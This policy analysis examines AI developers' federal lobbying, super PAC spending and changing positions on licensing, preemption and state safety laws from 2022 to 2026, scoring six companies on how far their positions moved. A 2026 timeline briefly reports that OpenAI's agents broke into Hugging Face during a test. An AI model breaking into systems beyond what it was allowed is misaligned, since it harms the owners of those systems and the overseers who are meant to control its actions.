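The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that lobby the federal government to report to Congress every quarter. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last three months of 2025 gives a single estimated total of $890,000, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It lists three issue areas (computing, intellectual property, and science and technology) with a few topics under each. One entry reads in full, "Artificial intelligence, copyright". The report also names four lobbyists and the offices they contacted, including the Senate, the House, the White House and the Commerce Department.

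The report does not break down the $890,000 by issue, name a bill or describe what OpenAI wanted. Trump signed his order against state AI laws during that quarter, and OpenAI's lobbyists contacted the White House. The lobbyists may have asked for the order, tried to change it or talked only about copyright.

Some companies' reports are more specific. In the same quarter, Google lobbied on at least a dozen federal bills about AI and children's online safety, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). But companies can file identical entries whether they support or oppose a bill.

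Nobody outside the companies can calculate how much they spend on AI policy, as Henshall (2024) noted in TIME after the number of organizations lobbying on AI rose from 158 to 451 in a year. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted lobbyists instead of dollars and found that more than 3,500, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported lobbying on AI at least once in 2025. That figure counts someone who raised AI at a single meeting the same as someone who worked on nothing else.

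The reports also reveal little about OpenAI's efforts to influence governors such as Newsom and Hochul, because the disclosure law covers only federal lobbying. Trade groups can also give developers access to officials that the developers' own spending totals would not reflect. In May 2026, a nonprofit belonging to the trade association ITI paid for a dozen congressional aides to spend three days in Austin, where they met executives of technology companies, including Google and Nvidia. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, points out that the Great American AI Act appeared four days after they returned. The draft was 269 pages long, so its sponsors had presumably written most of it before the trip. Still, the aides included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, and ITI was lobbying for preemption.

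### Federal lobbying totals

Lobbying budgets have grown fastest at the newer companies. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company, but barely more than the $5.8 million it spent a year earlier.

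Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, has published lobbying spending totals for most of the six developers. The figures below come from three of its analyses: *Social Media Platforms Assemble Influence Army in D.C* for 2023, *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* for 2025, and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) for April to June 2026. Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

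| Developer | 2023 | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.3 million | $26.29 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Google (all of Alphabet) | $14.3 million | $16.62 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $10.5 million | $10.1 million | About $3 million |
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $2.99 million | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | $210,000 or $280,000 | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| xAI (figures for X only) | $850,000 | $720,000 | $190,000 |

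The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives the lower figure for Anthropic in 2023, and Tech Edition (2025) gives the higher one. X, the social network that xAI bought in 2025, had its own reasons to lobby, so its spending is weak evidence of what xAI wanted.

Published totals differ partly because analysts count different things. For April to June 2026, Axios gives $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One gives $5.3 million for all of Alphabet. The Project On Government Oversight's percentages imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million that quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. The higher total may include fees reported by outside lobbying firms. A company's own figure should already include those fees, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure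 Data*, so adding them would count them twice. Both sets of figures show clear growth in lobbying spending.

The growth in lobbying budgets is harder to connect with changes of position. OpenAI hired its first federal lobbyists in November 2023, six months after Altman asked the Senate for licensing. By 2025, its budget had grown more than elevenfold and it had turned against licensing. Anthropic's budget grew at least as fast, but its position changed much less. Microsoft spent slightly less in 2025 than in 2023, although Smith had gone from endorsing licences to warning against approval before release.

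Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its lobbyists worked on AI safety standards, export controls, Pentagon procurement and AI in health care. Some of the increase probably paid for defending its own business, since it was in dispute with both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department.

Only some companies spent more on lobbying while Trump was preparing his order on state laws. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's spending rose to $6.5 million, but OpenAI's fell from $920,000 to $890,000 and Anthropic's from about $1 million to $840,000, according to Axios.

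### Leading the Future and Alex Bores

Election spending is better evidence of what a donor wants than a lobbying budget is, because a political committee has to choose which candidates to help or attack. Most of the AI industry's election money goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Some goes through "dark money" groups, which do not have to name their donors.

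Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to such groups before the 2026 midterm elections. That is about three times what the six developers spent on federal lobbying in 2025. The Center argues that the donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry, which has spent heavily in recent years to elect sympathetic legislators in both parties.

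The donors of the $180 million include Anthropic, so not all of the money went to opponents of regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

The best-known group is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder. It supports candidates who favour one national framework for AI that would override state rules.

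One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a Democratic New York State Assembly member and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for the US House. By late May 2026, the network had spent "well over $1 million" to stop him, according to Politico.

Bores could have voted against preemption in Congress, so opposing him fit the network's stated aim. The network may also have meant the campaign as a warning to other state legislators. If so, it did not deter the Illinois legislature, which passed an AI safety law requiring audits that same spring.

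### Meta and Google in California

Super PACs backed by Meta and Google focused on the California legislature, which had passed SB 1047 and SB 53. Politico reported in May 2026 that they had spent $10.7 million on ten Assembly and Senate races. Meta had set up a California committee in summer 2025 to support candidates who favoured lighter regulation of AI.

Both companies had opposed SB 1047 and asked the White House in 2025 to override state laws. They would have had less reason to spend this much on state legislators if they had been confident that the federal government would do so soon, so the spending seems meant to protect them in case preemption failed.

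California legislators vote on privacy, taxes and children's use of social media as well as AI, and all of these matter to Meta and Google. Meta's federal lobbying covers a similar range. A donation to a state candidate therefore can't show that the donor's main concern was frontier AI safety. The campaign against Bores, by contrast, singled out the sponsor of a frontier AI law.

### Anthropic and Public First Action

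In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Its leaders are Brad Carson, who criticised the Great American AI Act's "federal ceiling", and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. The group wants more transparency from AI developers and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress replaces them with stronger protections. Affiliated super PACs support candidates from each party, and one ran advertisements supporting Bores. People at or connected with the two leading AI laboratories were therefore funding opposite sides of the same House race.

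Anthropic's gift was more than six times its federal lobbying budget for 2025. The gift is unusually good evidence of the company's position because Anthropic gave it publicly, in its own name, and for aims that matched its statements.

The gift also served Anthropic's interests, because stricter rules can burden smaller competitors and a friendlier Congress might have protected the company from a hostile administration. Those motives would explain why Anthropic wanted such rules, but its support for them is still real.

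### When an executive's gift counts as the company's

It is less clear whether Brockman's donations reflect OpenAI's position. The company has treated them as personal. He used his own money, and executives' political opinions may differ from their employers'.

But Brockman's gifts are hard to separate from his company. His personal fortune depends heavily on OpenAI, which would benefit directly from lighter regulation. He also helps run the company and co-wrote its 2023 policy essay on superintelligence.

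Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to President Trump's political action committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That is more than eight times OpenAI's federal lobbying budget for 2025, so an official trying to learn what OpenAI's leaders care about might reasonably give the donation more weight than the lobbying. But people give to a president's committee for many reasons, so the donation is weak evidence of the couple's views on any particular AI bill.

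One way to tell whether a gift signals a new position is to compare its purpose with what the company was requesting in its own name at the time. When Leading the Future started in August 2025, OpenAI had already asked the White House for preemption, and that month it also asked California to accept compliance with other frameworks instead of the state's own rules. Brockman's support for the network was consistent with those requests. It suggested how strongly one of OpenAI's leaders felt about them but did not reveal a new position.

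By May 2026, OpenAI's public position and its president's political spending had diverged. The company endorsed the Illinois bill requiring audits at about the time Politico reported the spending against Bores. The signed endorsement is better evidence of the company's position in that period than the spending is. The spending is evidence that OpenAI's president was still funding a network with a different strategy, either because he disagreed with the endorsement or because he saw some advantage in pursuing both.

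Campaign Legal Center lists OpenAI, Brockman and Altman among the donors behind its $180 million total. The defence that Brockman's gifts were personal would be much weaker if OpenAI gave to the same groups, but the combined total does not show whether it did.

Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that OpenAI cares less about whether the states or Congress pass the rules than about who writes them. This would explain why the company could pursue reverse federalism in the states while its president, Brockman, helped to pay for a campaign for federal preemption, since either could produce a single standard that OpenAI had helped to shape.

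It also better explains the attack on Bores. OpenAI later listed the RAISE Act among the laws it had supported, even though its president helped fund a campaign against the law's sponsor. Bores had sponsored the stricter version, before Hochul rewrote it, so someone could consistently accept the law she signed and still want to keep him out of Congress. In that case, OpenAI's praise for the RAISE Act would apply only to the weakened version.

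### Spending and statements in the same months

The table compares each company's spending with its public position at about the same time.

| Company and period | Spending | Public position | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, spring 2026 | $1.2 million on federal lobbying; Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future | Endorsed the Illinois audit law; proposed compulsory federal testing | The gifts conflict with the endorsement; the lobbying report does not show a position |
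| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | More than $3.5 million on federal lobbying; $20 million to Public First Action | Asked for stricter state laws and a federal power to block models | Yes |
| Meta, 2025 | $26.29 million on federal lobbying, its highest annual total; a new California committee | Asked Washington to override state laws | Yes |
| Google, 2026 | $5.3 million on federal lobbying from April to June; California races | Proposed an industry-funded body under federal oversight | Broadly, though it kept spending on state politics |
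| Microsoft, 2025 | $10.1 million on federal lobbying, 2% less than in 2024 | Warned against approval before release | Its total does not show |
| xAI, 2025 and 2026 | Reported spending by X only | Few public statements | Too little evidence |

Among the AI firms, Meta's spending most closely matches its public statements. Its executives never asked the Senate for licensing, and it funded a group that advertised in favour of the 2025 moratorium. Minkin, writing for Issue One, found that eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, while Congress was considering the moratorium. Meta spent the most of the eight over the full year. The $36 million includes lobbying on subjects other than the moratorium.

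OpenAI's federal lobbying report for the second quarter of 2026 disclosed copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, and privacy as topics, according to Axios. These topics do not help explain the conflict over Bores. They also do not show either request Altman made to members of Congress that quarter, which were to fund more testing and to reject any requirement for federal approval.

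Anthropic's spending fits its public statements better than it fits the bill it circulated privately. Public First Action opposed preemption without stronger protections, and critics said the leaked draft lacked them. In a quarterly report, Anthropic could describe lobbying for either the June framework or that draft as work on "AI safety standards".

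## Private lobbying, interviews and timing as evidence of motive

Spending totals suggest how much a company cares about policy, but not why OpenAI asked for licences in 2023, called prior approval disastrous in 2025 and endorsed compulsory audits in 2026. Nobody outside the company can be certain of its motives, but dates can rule out some explanations. If OpenAI was already resisting strict rules in 2022, for example, it cannot have started because of an event in 2025.

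### Six explanations and their predictions

Several explanations could be partly true at once. Each makes a different prediction about when companies should have turned against licensing and state safety laws:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| A new administration hostile to regulation | Companies change position after the election of November 2024 |
| Real bills in place of abstract proposals | Companies resist once a text would bind them, whoever is in office |
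| Chinese competition after DeepSeek's R1 | China becomes an argument against domestic rules from January 2025 |
| Commercial interest | A leading company's support for licensing fades as rivals catch up |
| New staff | The position changes after new people take over policy |
| A sincere change of view | The change follows new evidence, and the company can say what it was |

Dates alone can hardly refute the explanation that a company changed its mind, since people can do that at any time. Testing it requires checking whether the reasons the company gave match what it was saying about risk.

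### What OpenAI asked of Brussels in 2022

The earliest evidence comes from documents that the European Commission released under freedom of information rules. Perrigo (2023) used them in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* to reconstruct OpenAI's lobbying on the draft EU AI Act. The draft imposed heavy duties, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems.

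Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022. According to the official record, the employees worried that the EU's AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. An unnamed Commission source told Perrigo that the employees "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

They did so that September, in a seven-page white paper. OpenAI wanted four changes:

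1. One draft clause exempted developers of general-purpose systems if they ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions, but not if they had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI wanted to exempt any developer that ruled out those uses, regularly assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it.
2. A proposal in the European Parliament would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text for human writing. OpenAI preferred to rely on the Act's separate rules about disclosing AI-generated content.
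3. A developer that substantially modified a system would have had to assess it against the Act again. OpenAI wanted to exempt safety improvements, on condition that the developer withdrew any that turned out to cause harm.
4. The draft treated many uses in education and employment as high-risk. OpenAI wanted to leave out minor ones, such as drafting a job advertisement for a person to review.

The first request had some merit. Under the draft wording, a developer that never looked for misuse would have faced less legal risk than one that did. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed up the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate". That is a little unfair, because OpenAI offered to make its assessments a legal condition of the exemption, but its suggested wording did not assign anyone outside the company to check them.

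The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the clause on human-seeming text. It also gave developers of large general models fewer duties than those for high-risk systems. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. It is unclear how much OpenAI's lobbying contributed, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar relief. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* repeats a warning from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule can match one group's wishes even if that group has not captured the regulator.

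Perrigo contrasted this private lobbying with Altman's public calls for regulation. The contrast is weaker than the headline implies, because OpenAI sent the white paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licensing. The one meeting from 2023 that Perrigo described was a demonstration of ChatGPT's safety features. OpenAI also pointed to the timing in its reply, saying that officials had asked for its views in 2022 and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since.

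Altman's public remarks are better evidence that he was asking for regulation and resisting it at the same time. In May 2023, the same month he testified before the Senate, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He soon withdrew the warning.

The two positions are still compatible, because OpenAI was resisting strict duties in Brussels on products it already sold, while Altman was proposing a licence in Washington for systems nobody had built yet. Someone who sincerely believed that only future models were dangerous might take both positions, and so might a company protecting its revenue. The documents don't settle which motive OpenAI had, but they show that it was seeking lighter duties for its own products more than two years before Trump returned to office or DeepSeek released R1.

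### What capture theory predicts about licensing

Suspicion of Altman's 2023 request usually rests on the theory of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971. Applied to AI licensing, it goes like this:

1. An established developer persuades the government to require a licence.
2. The developer already meets the conditions, or can easily afford to.
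3. New competitors cannot, or they lose time while they wait for approval.
4. The developer faces less competition, and the regulator goes on relying on it for technical advice.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, officials know much less about it than companies do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

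On this theory, a company should want licensing while it is ahead and lose interest once several rivals could qualify for a license just as easily. OpenAI's record roughly fits. In May 2023 it had the best-known chatbot and the leading model, GPT-4. By August 2024, when it opposed SB 1047, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had comparable models.

The design of OpenAI's proposed licence is hard to explain as an attempt to keep out imitators, because a competitor that merely matched existing models would not have needed one. A company afraid of being overtaken might still like that rule. Microsoft's proposal for licensed data centres is easier to explain by commercial interest, since the company sells cloud computing.

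*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and that the large ones have more often used existing rules to their advantage.

Later scholars widened capture theory to cover companies that weaken or prevent rules. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. If asking for a licence and opposing one are both signs of capture, no position a company takes could count against the theory. Congress also never passed a licensing law, so licensing did not capture American AI policy in 2023, whatever OpenAI intended.

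### The interviews of early 2024

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with people who had watched the lobbying closely. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, five researchers, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with Europeans. The team did not approach anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI.

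The interviewers asked what companies wanted from policy, then showed each person a table of ways to influence it and asked which mattered most. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently. The channels that came up most often were:

| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
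| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Control of information about AI systems | 9 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| The prestige of technical experts and executives | 7 |

Most of the experts feared industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those were doubtful. One said developers did not yet have enough of an AI business to defend. Another said raising barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars, because the cost already keeps most people out. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, at least so far.

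These counts measure what experts noticed, partly with prompting, not how often companies did each thing. The interviewees were also guessing at motives from outside. Wei and colleagues say that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, but one of the two sources they cite is Perrigo's article, so readers should not count this claim as separate evidence for the Brussels story.

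The study reports that, about a year before R1, companies were regularly telling policymakers that the United States had to avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an "AI arms race" with China. This is the study's most useful finding for dating the shift.

### The election, R1 and the letter of August 2024

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 came eleven weeks before the 2024 election and five months before R1, so neither event can have started it, and the company was already citing both China and a patchwork of state laws. It was not obviously preparing for a Trump presidency either. In the letter opposing the bill, OpenAI's Jason Kwon praised Biden's executive order on AI and noted that two prominent California Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, also objected to the bill. He cited a Washington Post article Altman had published that July, which argued for sharing American AI with allies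 to spread democratic values.

The change of government better explains OpenAI's next step, its request for preemption in March 2025. That month, Lehane told Axios (2025) that it was time to accelerate AI policy for the Trump era. Axios wrote that the leading companies' message had gone from "begging for regulation" to confidence about growth and beating China.

R1 may have pushed in the same direction, and OpenAI did use it as evidence. But DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, so comparing dates cannot separate their effects. Anthropic faced the same president and the same Chinese competitor that spring and did not ask for preemption, so the two events did not force AI companies to seek it.

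The arrival of real bills fits the record better than either of the other explanations. OpenAI resisted parts of the AI Act in 2022 and all of SB 1047 in 2024, under different governments and with different rivals. In 2023, it supported licensing when no legislature was about to require a licence. But no bill ever matched the 2023 proposal, which weakens this explanation. SB 1047 was a state bill and contained no licence, so OpenAI could say it was waiting for the right bill.

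In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had "consistently argued" for federal guidelines, so by its own account its position had not shifted. This is fair as to which level of government should act, but it leaves out what the company wanted the federal government to do, which included issuing licences in 2023 but not in 2025.

### New staff and changed minds

Chris Lehane, a former Democratic political strategist, joined OpenAI in 2024 and was signing its main policy proposals by March 2025. His arrival cannot explain the Brussels white paper. He may have had some influence on the SB 1047 letter, though Kwon signed it. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 essay on superintelligence, left the company in May 2024, and his departure may also have mattered.

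But the other two authors, Altman and Brockman, stayed at OpenAI, and Altman himself gave both Senate testimonies. Brad Smith spoke for Microsoft both when it endorsed licences and when it warned against pre-approval. New staff may have changed how OpenAI argued, and perhaps how hard, but staff changes can't explain why the same executives said different things.

Altman explained his change by saying that experience had made him "more afraid" of excessive regulation, and he may well have meant it. He did not say that powerful models had turned out safer than he expected, so he may have lost confidence in regulators without worrying any less about the technology. Smith did not explain his change.

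### OpenAI's turn in 2026

The same method works on OpenAI's move back towards binding rules. The main events of 2026 came in this order:

- By 6 April, OpenAI had published policy ideas that included audits and incident reporting.
- In May, it endorsed the Illinois bill requiring audits.
- On 3 June, it proposed compulsory federal testing.
- In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.
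- On 21 August, it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in development.
- In early September, it released GPT-6 Astra after a delay over cybersecurity.
- On 9 September, it asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules.

The shift in position began at least three months before the break-in, so the break-in cannot have caused it. The break-in does explain the August request, which addressed the gap that the break-in had exposed.

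Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) dates the reversal to September, which is too late given the endorsement in May and the blueprint in June. But one detail of the September request may have been new. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among OpenAI's requests. In June the company had proposed that developers decide on release after seeing the government's findings. If a gate means that a model that fails the evaluation cannot be released, OpenAI had largely returned to the tests Altman described in 2023. If it means only that a model must be evaluated before release, little had changed since June.

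New staff are an even weaker explanation for this change than for the earlier one. Lehane led the campaign for preemption and then the campaign for state laws. Curi (2026) reported on the larger policy team in September, in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, after the company had already changed course.

The dates fit well with the explanation that OpenAI became interested in state laws because preemption failed in Congress, and Politico called reverse federalism a "backup strategy". But this doesn't explain OpenAI's support for audits, which the California and New York laws did not require.

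Public opinion might be the missing reason. In the same interview, Lehane said that a government role in AI "gives confidence to the public", and he presented relatively strong rules as a way to halt or reverse growing opposition to the technology. This opposition builds gradually, so his explanation can't be tested against a specific date. But it deserves some weight because a company gains little by admitting that it supports safety rules partly to improve its industry's reputation.

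In September, Lehane gave a more flattering reason, writing that "a new chapter in AI capabilities" required new policy. Others had already drawn that conclusion from Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate after the announcement, most visible among Trump administration officials, and notes that Lori Trahan cited Mythos as her reason for backing a federal bill.

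OpenAI had probably drafted its April ideas before that announcement. But it could see what its unreleased models could do, so alarm about dangerous capabilities could still have preceded the ideas. That same month, however, the company supported the Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for disasters, which is hard to reconcile with alarm. Nathan Calvin, who thought the ideas on audits and incident reports were good, was referring to the campaign against Alex Bores when he told Fortune (2026) that he hoped OpenAI would now stop "attacking politicians pushing the very policies" it was endorsing.

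Commercial interest is the hardest explanation to separate from a sincere concern about safety. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because their competitors then have to spend the money too. OpenAI's August request followed that pattern. By then it was already paying for tighter security around models in development, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. It also knew that such costs hurt smaller companies most. A year earlier, when it was asking for fewer state requirements, it had told Newsom, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

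A company that had simply learned from an accident would also have fixed its own security before asking for a law, so the dates don't establish motive. A better test is how a company responds to a duty that goes beyond its current practice. OpenAI objected to one such duty, the proposed Massachusetts evaluations, in the same month that it asked California for stricter rules. That suggests cost was at least part of its thinking, although a company that sincerely wanted federal evaluators might also have objected.

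## Which firms changed most, and whether safety branding predicted it

Anyone can measure how far a company's public position moved, even if its motives stay uncertain. One simple way is to score each of the six developers from 0 to 2 for 2023, 2025 and 2026 on each of three questions: whether it supported government approval before release, whether it supported binding federal safety duties, and whether it accepted state safety laws.

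### How the scores work

| Question | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval before release | Wanted the government to be able to refuse the release of the most capable models | Wanted compulsory tests without a general veto, wanted a power to stop some models, or was open to licensing | Rejected approval, or proposed rules that leave release to the company |
| Binding federal safety duties | Asked for compulsory duties that include outside audits or tests | Asked for lighter duties, such as publication, or for rules from industry regulators or an industry body | Proposed only voluntary arrangements, or asked for freedom from restrictions |
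| State safety laws | Supported state bills on frontier safety without asking legislators to drop a main duty | Supported some bills and resisted others | Asked for a federal override, or opposed the bills |

The scores count only positions that a company took in its own name, including its executives' testimony. They exclude trade association letters, personal donations and leaked drafts. If a company's statements in one year conflict, the score reflects the more specific one. Asking for a "federal framework" adds no points by itself, because a framework could consist entirely of voluntary measures. A dash means missing evidence, not a score of 0.

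States had not yet begun to pass frontier safety laws in 2023, so no company has a score on that question for that year. The scores also leave out 2024, including the fight over SB 1047.

### OpenAI as a worked example

OpenAI scores 2 on government approval for 2023, when Altman proposed a revocable licence and tests that models would have to pass, and 0 for 2025, when he called prior approval disastrous. The next morning, Goldman (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman goes to Washington to talk AI* that senators had hardly challenged Altman about his "change of heart".

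The 2026 score is 1, though it is harder to settle. In June, OpenAI proposed compulsory federal tests without a veto, which is worth 1. Altman was urging Congress that same week to reject approval requirements, The Next Web reported, so a strict scorer might give 0. The evaluation gates that Stanciuc reported in September would be worth 2 if they could stop a release. The score is based on the June plan because it is the most specific of the three.

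OpenAI scores 2 on federal duties for the tests and audits it backed in 2023, and 0 for the voluntary scheme it offered the White House in 2025. Its score returns to 2 in 2026 because its June plan included mandatory annual audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top executive had also endorsed a federal measure on outside safety reviews, evidently the FRONTIER Act.

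On state laws, it scores 0 for 2025, when it asked for preemption, and 1 for 2026, when it endorsed the Illinois audit law but asked Massachusetts to drop its model evaluations.

The last step is to add up the changes, ignoring their direction:

- Government approval went from 2 to 0 to 1, so the change is 2 + 1 = 3.
- Federal duties went from 2 to 0 to 2, so the change is 2 + 2 = 4.
- State laws went from 0 to 1, so the change is 1.

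OpenAI's total is 8, from five comparisons between one scored year and the next.

### The six developers

Each cell gives the scores for 2023, 2025 and 2026 in that order. When the 2025 score is missing, the comparison is between 2023 and 2026.

| Developer | Government approval | Federal duties | State laws | Sum of changes | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | –, 0, 1 | 8 | 5 |
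| Anthropic | 1, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 2 | –, 2, 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Microsoft | 2, 0, – | 2, –, – | –, 0, – | 2 | 1 |
| Google | 1, –, – | 1, –, 1 | –, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Meta | –, 0, – | –, 0, – | –, 0, – | Unknown | 0 |
| xAI | –, –, – | –, –, – | –, –, – | Unknown | 0 |

Only 28 of the 54 possible scores exist. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 16 of them, so comparing those two companies with each other is reasonably safe. Results for the other four depend heavily on one or two statements. For example, Microsoft's 0 on state laws comes from Brad Smith's friendly answer when Cruz asked about a moratorium or some other form of preemption.

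Meta's 2025 scores are all 0 because it asked Washington that year to override state laws and leave openly available models unrestricted. Google's first two scores reflect Walker's openness to licensing in 2023 and his preference for industry regulators. In 2026, Google gets 1 on federal duties for proposing an industry-funded body and 0 on state laws for objecting to the Massachusetts evaluations.

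Trade associations' positions could fill some of the gaps, but they can conflict with a member's own. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the Illinois audit law. It also lists three groups through which Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act. On that evidence, Meta would get another 0 on state laws in 2026. But TechNet opposed California's SB 53 in a year when Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, was a member. Counting trade groups would mean recording Anthropic as both for and against SB 53.

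Executives' donations cause a similar problem. Greg Brockman co-founded Leading the Future, but Chris Lehane says OpenAI does not directly fund any super PAC, according to the Future of Life Institute. Counting Brockman's money as OpenAI's would lower the company's 2026 score on state laws, even though it endorsed one that year.

### How the ranking depends on the measure

The same scores produce different answers to the question of who changed most:

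| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sum of changes | OpenAI 8, Anthropic 4, Microsoft 2, Google 0 |
| Average change per comparison | Microsoft 2, OpenAI 1.6, Anthropic 0.8, Google 0 |
| Net change on the two federal questions, 2023 to 2026 | OpenAI down 1, Anthropic unchanged |
| Support in 2026, out of the points available | Anthropic 5 of 6, OpenAI 4 of 6, Google 1 of 4 |

Microsoft has the highest average change because its only available comparison is its move from endorsing licences to warning against pre-approval. Its average might be much lower if it had said more in 2026. OpenAI looks nearly steady by net change because it dropped most of its 2023 position and later returned to much of it. The sum of changes better shows how reliable a company's word was, because a legislator who relied on OpenAI's 2023 testimony while drafting a bill in 2025 would have lost the company's support.

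OpenAI also stays first when the doubtful scores change, up to a point. Four of them matter most:

- OpenAI's 2026 score on approval could be 0, because of what Altman told Congress.
- Its 2025 score on federal duties could be 1, because Altman told the Senate that self-regulation was not enough.
- Anthropic's 2023 score on approval could be 2, if Amodei meant the government to decide whether a model had passed its tests.
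- Anthropic's 2026 score on state laws could be 1, because of the bill it circulated privately.

Changing any three of these brings the two companies level at best. Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, by 6 to 5, only if all four change.

Google changed least of the companies that have a total, and it had the lowest support in 2026 of the three scored for that year. It never asked for a licence, so it had no such request to withdraw. Meta has no 2023 scores, so we can't tell whether it changed, but in 2025 it scored 0 on all three questions, as did OpenAI. Critics accused only OpenAI of a reversal. The accusation was accurate, but both companies would have been equally unhelpful to a senator seeking support for a safety bill in 2025.

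OpenAI's positions changed the most in total and Google's the least, but by 2026 OpenAI supported stricter rules than Google. Which company deserves more credit depends on whether the reader wants to predict a company's next position or find allies for a bill now.

### Anthropic's fall and rise

Anthropic changed too. It lost a point on each of the two federal questions between 2023 and 2025, when it moved from supporting compulsory tests before release to supporting a transparency standard. It regained both points with its June 2026 framework, in which it also asked for fines tied to a developer's worldwide revenue that rise with each repeated violation.

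In an essay that month, Amodei explained the increase. He wrote that transparency came first because evidence from published reports could help legislators write precise laws once the risks were clearer, and "now the risks are clearly here". This is a sensible explanation of the move from 2025 to 2026, but it does not explain the earlier drop, since he had already asked the Senate for compulsory tests in 2023, when the risks were less clear than in 2025.

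The essay compares AI with cars, airplanes and drugs. American law requires government approval of each new aircraft design and each new drug, but not of each new car. The airplane and drug comparisons would therefore justify a score of 2 on government approval, but Anthropic's framework is closer to the rules for cars, so it gets 1.

### Testing the safety brand

A safety-branded developer is one that presents AI safety as a main reason for its existence, either in its founding documents or in its public identity. Only Anthropic qualifies under a narrow definition, but OpenAI also qualifies under a broader one because of its 2018 charter.

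Anthropic is the only company known to have supported binding federal duties in all three years. That fits the idea that safety branding predicts consistency, but the fit could easily be luck. Suppose that branding makes no difference, and that each of the six companies was equally likely to be the one that kept its support. The chance that the consistent company would also be a safety-branded one is then the number of branded companies divided by six:

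| Who counts as safety-branded | Chance of a match by luck |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 in 6 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 2 in 6, or 1 in 3 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | 3 in 6, or 1 in 2 |

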